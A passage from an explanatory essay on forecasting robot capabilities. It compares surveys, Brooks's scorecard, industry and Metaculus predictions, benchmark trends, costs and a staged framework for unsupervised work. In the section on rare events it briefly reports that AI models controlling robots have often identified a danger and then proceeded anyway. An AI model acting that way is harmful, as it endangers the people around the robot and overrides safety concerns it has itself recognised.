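| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Apparently not met, so more than four years late |
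| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, without specialised hardware | Late 2024 | Apparently not met, so about two years late |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | Early 2028 | Met in substance in April 2026, almost two years early |

Robots now fold some garments very reliably, but none seems to have matched a shop worker's speed on mixed clothing. Robots have done much better at running. In April 2026, a humanoid made by the Chinese phone company Honor ran the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than any human has run the distance. At that pace, 5 km takes just under 12 minutes, which is also well under the human record.

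This pattern fits the rest of the field's history, in which moving around has been easier to automate than handling objects. The researchers also badly misjudged how physical tasks would compare with intellectual ones. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition in about 2050, almost three decades after the laundry robot. AI reached that standard by the end of 2025, while the laundry milestone remained unmet.

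The think tank Rethink Priorities checked the survey's short-term forecasts across all kinds of tasks and calculated a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average of (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so zero is perfect. The surveyed researchers did only slightly better than someone who answered 50% to every question, who would score 0.25.

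Later respondents pushed many of the dates back. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey in 2022 and in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. Of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016, 15 had later dates. Respondents in 2016 had expected laundry folding to be feasible by 2022, but those in 2023 gave it at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The 2023 survey also added a harder physical task, installing the electrical wiring in a new house, which was one of only six tasks out of 39 that respondents did not expect to be feasible within a decade.

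Any single date from these surveys is unreliable, partly because they count a task as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A task could therefore become feasible years before anyone demonstrates a robot that does it, let alone sells one. An unmet milestone may partly reflect a lack of interest in the task, especially when the task involves LEGO.

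Second, forecasts depend on how the question is worded. Half of the respondents estimated how likely an event was to happen by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which it would reach given probabilities. For machines outperforming people at every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 17.

A larger gap appeared when the researchers asked about occupations instead of tasks. The 2023 forecast gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for every occupation was 2116. An occupation is mostly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year difference. A forecast for "robots doing physical work" could easily shift by decades depending on how the question is framed.

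### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) concludes that they held up well but were slightly too optimistic, although many readers found them very pessimistic in 2018.

By mid-2026, he was confident enough to score some predictions before their dates:

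| Prediction from 2018 | Earliest date | Brooks's view in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Correct, because Waymo can't expand that fast in 2027 |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | Correct, with no repeatable demonstration of even one kind |
| Robot that carries a parcel from the vehicle to inside the front door | 2028 | Correct, with no plausible demonstration |
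| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | No demonstration yet |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Still open |

The taxi prediction looks likely to hold, though Waymo has grown faster than Brooks expected. He thought it would reach ten major cities in 2026, and it was in 14 by September. To reach 50 by the end of 2027, it would have to expand 3.6-fold.

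The record is impressive, but a "no earlier than" prediction counts as correct for as long as the event hasn't happened. Someone who predicted in 2018 that no new robot would work before 2050 would have a near-perfect score until the first one did. Such a scorecard is useful for identifying other people's overly optimistic forecasts, but it is a poor way to tell whether its author was too pessimistic.

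Brooks also sets his own criteria for whether his predictions have come true. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's service already looks much like that, but he lists the prediction as open. He argues that companies originally promised cars that needed no human help, whereas Waymo relies on remote staff and gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. His stricter definition is useful for anyone interested in unsupervised work, although most passengers would say driverless taxis have arrived.

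His newer predictions run to 2036. He expects that the dexterity of deployed robots "will remain pathetic compared to human hands", and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to work close to people unless somebody invents new mechanical systems. He supports this with a list of 12 weaknesses in humanoids and in their makers' claims, including batteries that last minutes and robots that cannot get up after a fall.

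Parts of that list were soon out of date. Its first point was that companies making big promises had not shown their robots doing practical work, but by June AGIBOT's humanoids were sorting tens of thousands of tablets in a factory. Those robots roll on wheels, however, and Brooks had predicted that successful "humanoids" would gradually lose their legs and keep the name. A forecaster who counts wheeled machines will therefore date the arrival of humanoids years earlier than one who counts only machines with legs.

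### What today's forecasts count as success

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. Their reasons for expecting a "yes" included Chinese mass production, the fact that many robots already cost less than that, and uncertainty about how the site would judge the result. The main reason they gave against it was that complex tasks still required teleoperation. A robot that learned to fold a towel from video but failed one time in three might satisfy the question, even though it would be too unreliable to do the laundry unsupervised.

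Industry experts at the Boao Forum, a conference in China, predicted that humanoids would reach the market at scale in two to ten years, according to Caixin Global's *Bringing Humanoid Robots to Market* (2026). Wang Xiaogang, chair of ACE Robotics, expected a tipping point by 2027, when the supply of robot data would have grown from 100,000 hours to 10 million. Chen Jianyu, founder of the humanoid company Robot Era, expected commercial viability in five to ten years. Both men sell robots, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain the difference between their forecasts. Collecting the extra data is feasible, since 5,000 robots working 2,000 hours each would produce it in a year, but it is much less certain that the data would make robots reliable.

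Company targets have often been more aggressive. Elon Musk said in 2022 that people could probably buy Tesla's Optimus robot "within three to five years" (O'Brien, 2025, *‘The question is really just how long it will take’*). In January 2026, he conceded that Optimus could not yet do really useful factory work. Many participants at an industry conference O'Brien attended doubted that truly humanlike robots would arrive soon.

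Brooks cites a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. Companies shipped roughly 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, which suggests about 44,000 for the year. If shipments quadrupled every year, the total by the end of 2030 would be 15 million, and almost all would have to go to American homes for the forecast to hold. SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches grew by 38% a year over eight years, which Brooks considers very fast for a complex technology.

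Economists who ask when robots will be cheaper than people forecast later dates. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will grow about 9% a year and take 40 years to reach 10%. If the share doubled every two years instead, it would reach 10% in about a decade, so the forecast depends heavily on whether Chinese manufacturers have made prices fall faster than they did in the past.

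| Source of the forecast | Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | 74% chance before 2030 | A robot that learns from video goes on sale for under $20,000 |
| Experts at the Boao Forum | 2028 to 2036 | Humanoids reach the market at scale |
| Musk | 2025 to 2027 | The public can buy an Optimus |
| Brooks | Later than 2036 | Deployed robots approach human dexterity |
| Anthropic, from past prices | About 2066 | Robots undercut people on 10% of job tasks |

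Nearly all of these forecasts could come true together. A $20,000 robot could go on sale in 2029, sell widely in 2034, and still have clumsy hands and cost more than a person for most work.

None of them gives a date for unsupervised work. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel doesn't either, although people sometimes cite its dates in discussions of robots. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047 for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly *non-physical* occupation. Robots might still be unable to do a plumber's job after those dates, or they could clean hotel rooms long before then. A comparable 2026 panel on physical work is hard to find.

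### Extending the trends

Forecasters can also measure how fast robots are improving and extrapolate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks a system's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. In a 2025 comparison across several fields, METR found that time horizons in software and mathematics doubled every few months, while the horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system doubled about every 20 months.

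The difference matters a great deal for unsupervised work. A robot that fails once every 8 hours would have to reach 800 hours between failures to complete 99% of eight-hour shifts. That hundredfold improvement requires 6.6 doublings, which would take just under four years at seven months each, a pace typical of software, or 11 years at Tesla's pace.

Tesla's figures come from drivers' own reports and cover one company's product, so they are a rough guide. They also predate the language models that began to control robots well in September 2026. But driving is the only physical task in the comparison with years of real-world use, and it was the one that improved slowly.

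Playground projects much faster progress. If the pace since September continues for a year, the best language model would finish about nine in ten of RoboDojo-RC's hardest real-robot tasks, up from one in ten today. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter.

Going from one success in ten to nine in ten means raising the odds from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1, an 81-fold increase. Playground's index compares models with each other, and the leader's odds of beating its rivals have lately doubled every five weeks. At that rate, they would rise more than 1,300-fold in a year. The same increase in the odds of completing a task would bring the success rate above 99%, so Playground's "nine in ten" implies that task completion will improve more slowly than performance against rivals.

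Extending the same two rates further gives these dates:

| Success on the hardest tasks | Odds of success | Recent pace (81-fold a year) | Two-year pace (threefold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | Late 2026 | Late 2026 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | Late 2027 | Late 2030 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | Mid-2028 | Early 2033 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | Late 2028 | Early 2035 |

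Playground did not extend its projection beyond a year, and there are good reasons for caution. The estimate of the recent pace is based on three months of data, and mostly on two models released eight days apart. Models built specifically for robots are also still improving at the slower rate.

Forecasts also depend on the source of the gains. Across 21 language models, robot skill closely follows coding skill, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but the newest leading models have far higher robot scores than their coding skill would predict. Between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose by 20 points and the robot rating by only 70. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, coding rose by 7 points and the robot rating by 317. Playground believes AI companies have started to train specifically for robot control. If so, three months of data is too little to tell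 whether they are making easy gains that will soon run out or are at the start of a long effort, as they were with coding a few years ago.

Even if the models keep improving, the robot's other parts limit its success rate. Suppose a jammed finger or a lost network connection ruins one attempt in 100. Even with a perfect model, the robot would then succeed at most 99% of the time, or at odds of 99 to 1. It could not reach the last row of the table until engineers improved the hardware or the robot learned to recover from such faults.

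The benchmark would also have to resemble the job. Most tests reset the scene after every attempt, but an unsupervised robot has to start each task wherever the last one ended. A robot that completes nine in ten benchmark tasks could therefore still get stuck within a few hours of working alone.

### Could it happen quickly?

The strongest evidence for short timelines is that the newest models improved in several areas where there had been little progress for a year. In Playground's data, these areas include precision tasks, which sceptics had reason to consider a lasting obstacle.

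AI could also speed up robotics research. Language models already write control software, build simulations and train small controllers, so a robotics team could test many more ideas. Physical experiments are harder to speed up because each trial, such as folding a towel, has to run in real time, but a company can run many trials in parallel. By the rule of three, showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If each trial takes five minutes, 100 robots could finish them in two and a half hours.

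Cheap hardware makes large fleets possible, but the savings depend on supervision. Suppose a $20,000 robot lasts three years at 2,000 hours a year and works at half human speed. The robot costs $3.33 an hour, and its attendant earns $20:

| Arrangement | Cost of the work a person does in one hour |
|---|---|
| One attendant for each robot | $46.67 |
| One attendant for six robots | $13.33 |
| No attendant | $6.67 |

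This leaves out repairs, electricity and computing. At current prices, direct control by a language model would wipe out the savings, since $12 for a three-minute attempt is $240 an hour. But with a cheaper controller, the robot would pay for itself well before it could work alone. Companies would then have a reason to deploy thousands of supervised robots and collect data from their failures, as Waymo did with its cars.

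### Or take decades?

Rare events are the main reason to expect a long wait for autonomous robots. Waymo's cars still mishandle closed lanes after more than 271 million miles, and homes are less orderly than roads. An optimist could argue that a general-purpose model doesn't need to encounter each rare event first, because its training data describes almost all of them. A Waymo car needed new software to remember an officer's signal, while a language model could infer from general knowledge that the signal still applied. However, models controlling robots have often identified a danger and then proceeded anyway, so knowledge of rare events isn't enough by itself.

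Safety tests take much longer than tests of ordinary reliability. A fleet of 1,000 robots working day and night, at five minutes a task, would take about 104 days to complete the 30 million injury-free tasks needed to show an injury rate below one in ten million. A company could manage this once, but if it released a major software update every month, it could not finish the test before the software changed. It would have to rely on evidence from earlier versions or put the safety functions in a separate system that rarely changes.

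Hardware wear may be less of a barrier for arms than for hands. Brooks reports that one of his former company's Sawyer robots, which have an arm but no legs, worked in an Oregon factory until late 2025 and ran for 35,236 hours, or almost 17 years of 40-hour weeks. Hands are much more delicate. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) reports that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some companies have fitted thousands into a robot fingertip, but none has made them durable enough for heavy use. A factory could replace worn fingertips every week, as it already replaces drill bits, but doing so would be much less convenient in a household.

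Liability will probably delay robots in some jobs far more than in others. A heavier robot does more damage when it falls, so many manufacturers are making humanoids lighter. But a light robot isn't strong enough to support an elderly person, which is one of the main reasons to want a humanoid in a home. Rachman and colleagues imagine care homes in 2036 where humanoids make beds and carry coffee, leaving staff free to look after residents. Those robots could be light, or have wheels, because they wouldn't need to lift people. A company could accept liability for these jobs long before it did for supporting residents, where a mistake could break someone's hip.

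Manufacturing and adoption come last. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* argues that people confuse four processes that run at different speeds. A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype can appear within months. Mass adoption of a finished product typically takes 20 years or more even for software, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years. In 1987, Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a freeway, and Waymo's fleet is still tiny compared with the number of cars in the United States.

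When a reader of that essay suggested that technology now spreads faster, Brooks replied that people have always thought their own time was different. ChatGPT is a strong counterexample for software, since it reached hundreds of millions of users in little more than two years. But those users already owned a phone or a computer, whereas factories would still have to build the humanoid that each household AI would need.

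### Forecasting one stage at a time

Much of the disagreement disappears if a forecast names the job and the stage. The table below uses five stages and three jobs:

| Stage | Driverless taxis | Folding towels | Helping someone out of bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: the robot does the job at least once | Reached in the 2007 city race | Reached | Not reached convincingly |
| Reliable in one place: at least 99% success over thousands of attempts | Reached in Phoenix by 2020 | Reached in a commercial laundry | Not reached |
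| Reliable in new places: the same rate with no data from the site | Partly reached, since Waymo maps each city first | Not reached, with 62% success at four-towel tasks in new homes | Not reached |
| Unsupervised: nobody watches or stands by to help | Not reached, since remote staff are on duty | Not reached | Not reached |
| Widespread: robots do a tenth of the work | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

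The 99% threshold is strict enough for towels, but taxis and care work need much stricter ones. The stages can also come in a different order. A robot could work unsupervised in one warehouse for years without becoming reliable in new places, and supervised robots could become widespread first.

The most useful number for the fourth stage is how often a person has to step in. Brooks expects the profitability of driverless taxis to depend on this rate. He contrasts Waymo with his own company, Robust AI, whose mobile robots work in warehouses and factories across North America with no remote operators. These robots still have some human help available, because people nearby can grab and redirect them.

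A forecaster can then estimate the chance of each stage, assuming the robot has passed the one before, and multiply. For a robot that folds a household's laundry by the end of 2030, somebody might choose these figures:

| Stage | Chance, if the robot passes the stage before | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable in one place | 95% | 95% |
| Reliable in new homes | 60% | 57% |
| Unsupervised | 50% | 29% |
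| In a tenth of US homes | 2% | 0.6% |

The inputs are illustrative, but they show how an enthusiast who cites the 57% and a sceptic who cites the 0.6% can hold the same beliefs.

Multiplying the stages' probabilities can make an outcome look too unlikely if the forecaster treats the stages as independent. A model good enough to fold laundry in any home would probably also be better at detecting its own mistakes. A forecaster who put the chance of unsupervised work at 50% based on today's robots should therefore choose a higher figure for a robot that already works in new homes. Using 80% would raise the chance of unsupervised laundry by 2030 from 29% to 46%.

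The stages also show which news should change a forecast. A video of a robot folding a new kind of garment adds little evidence, because robots passed the demonstration stage for laundry years ago. If robots folded laundry for a month in 30 strangers' homes, with nobody tidying up between attempts and a public record of every time they needed human help, that would be a good reason to forecast an earlier date.
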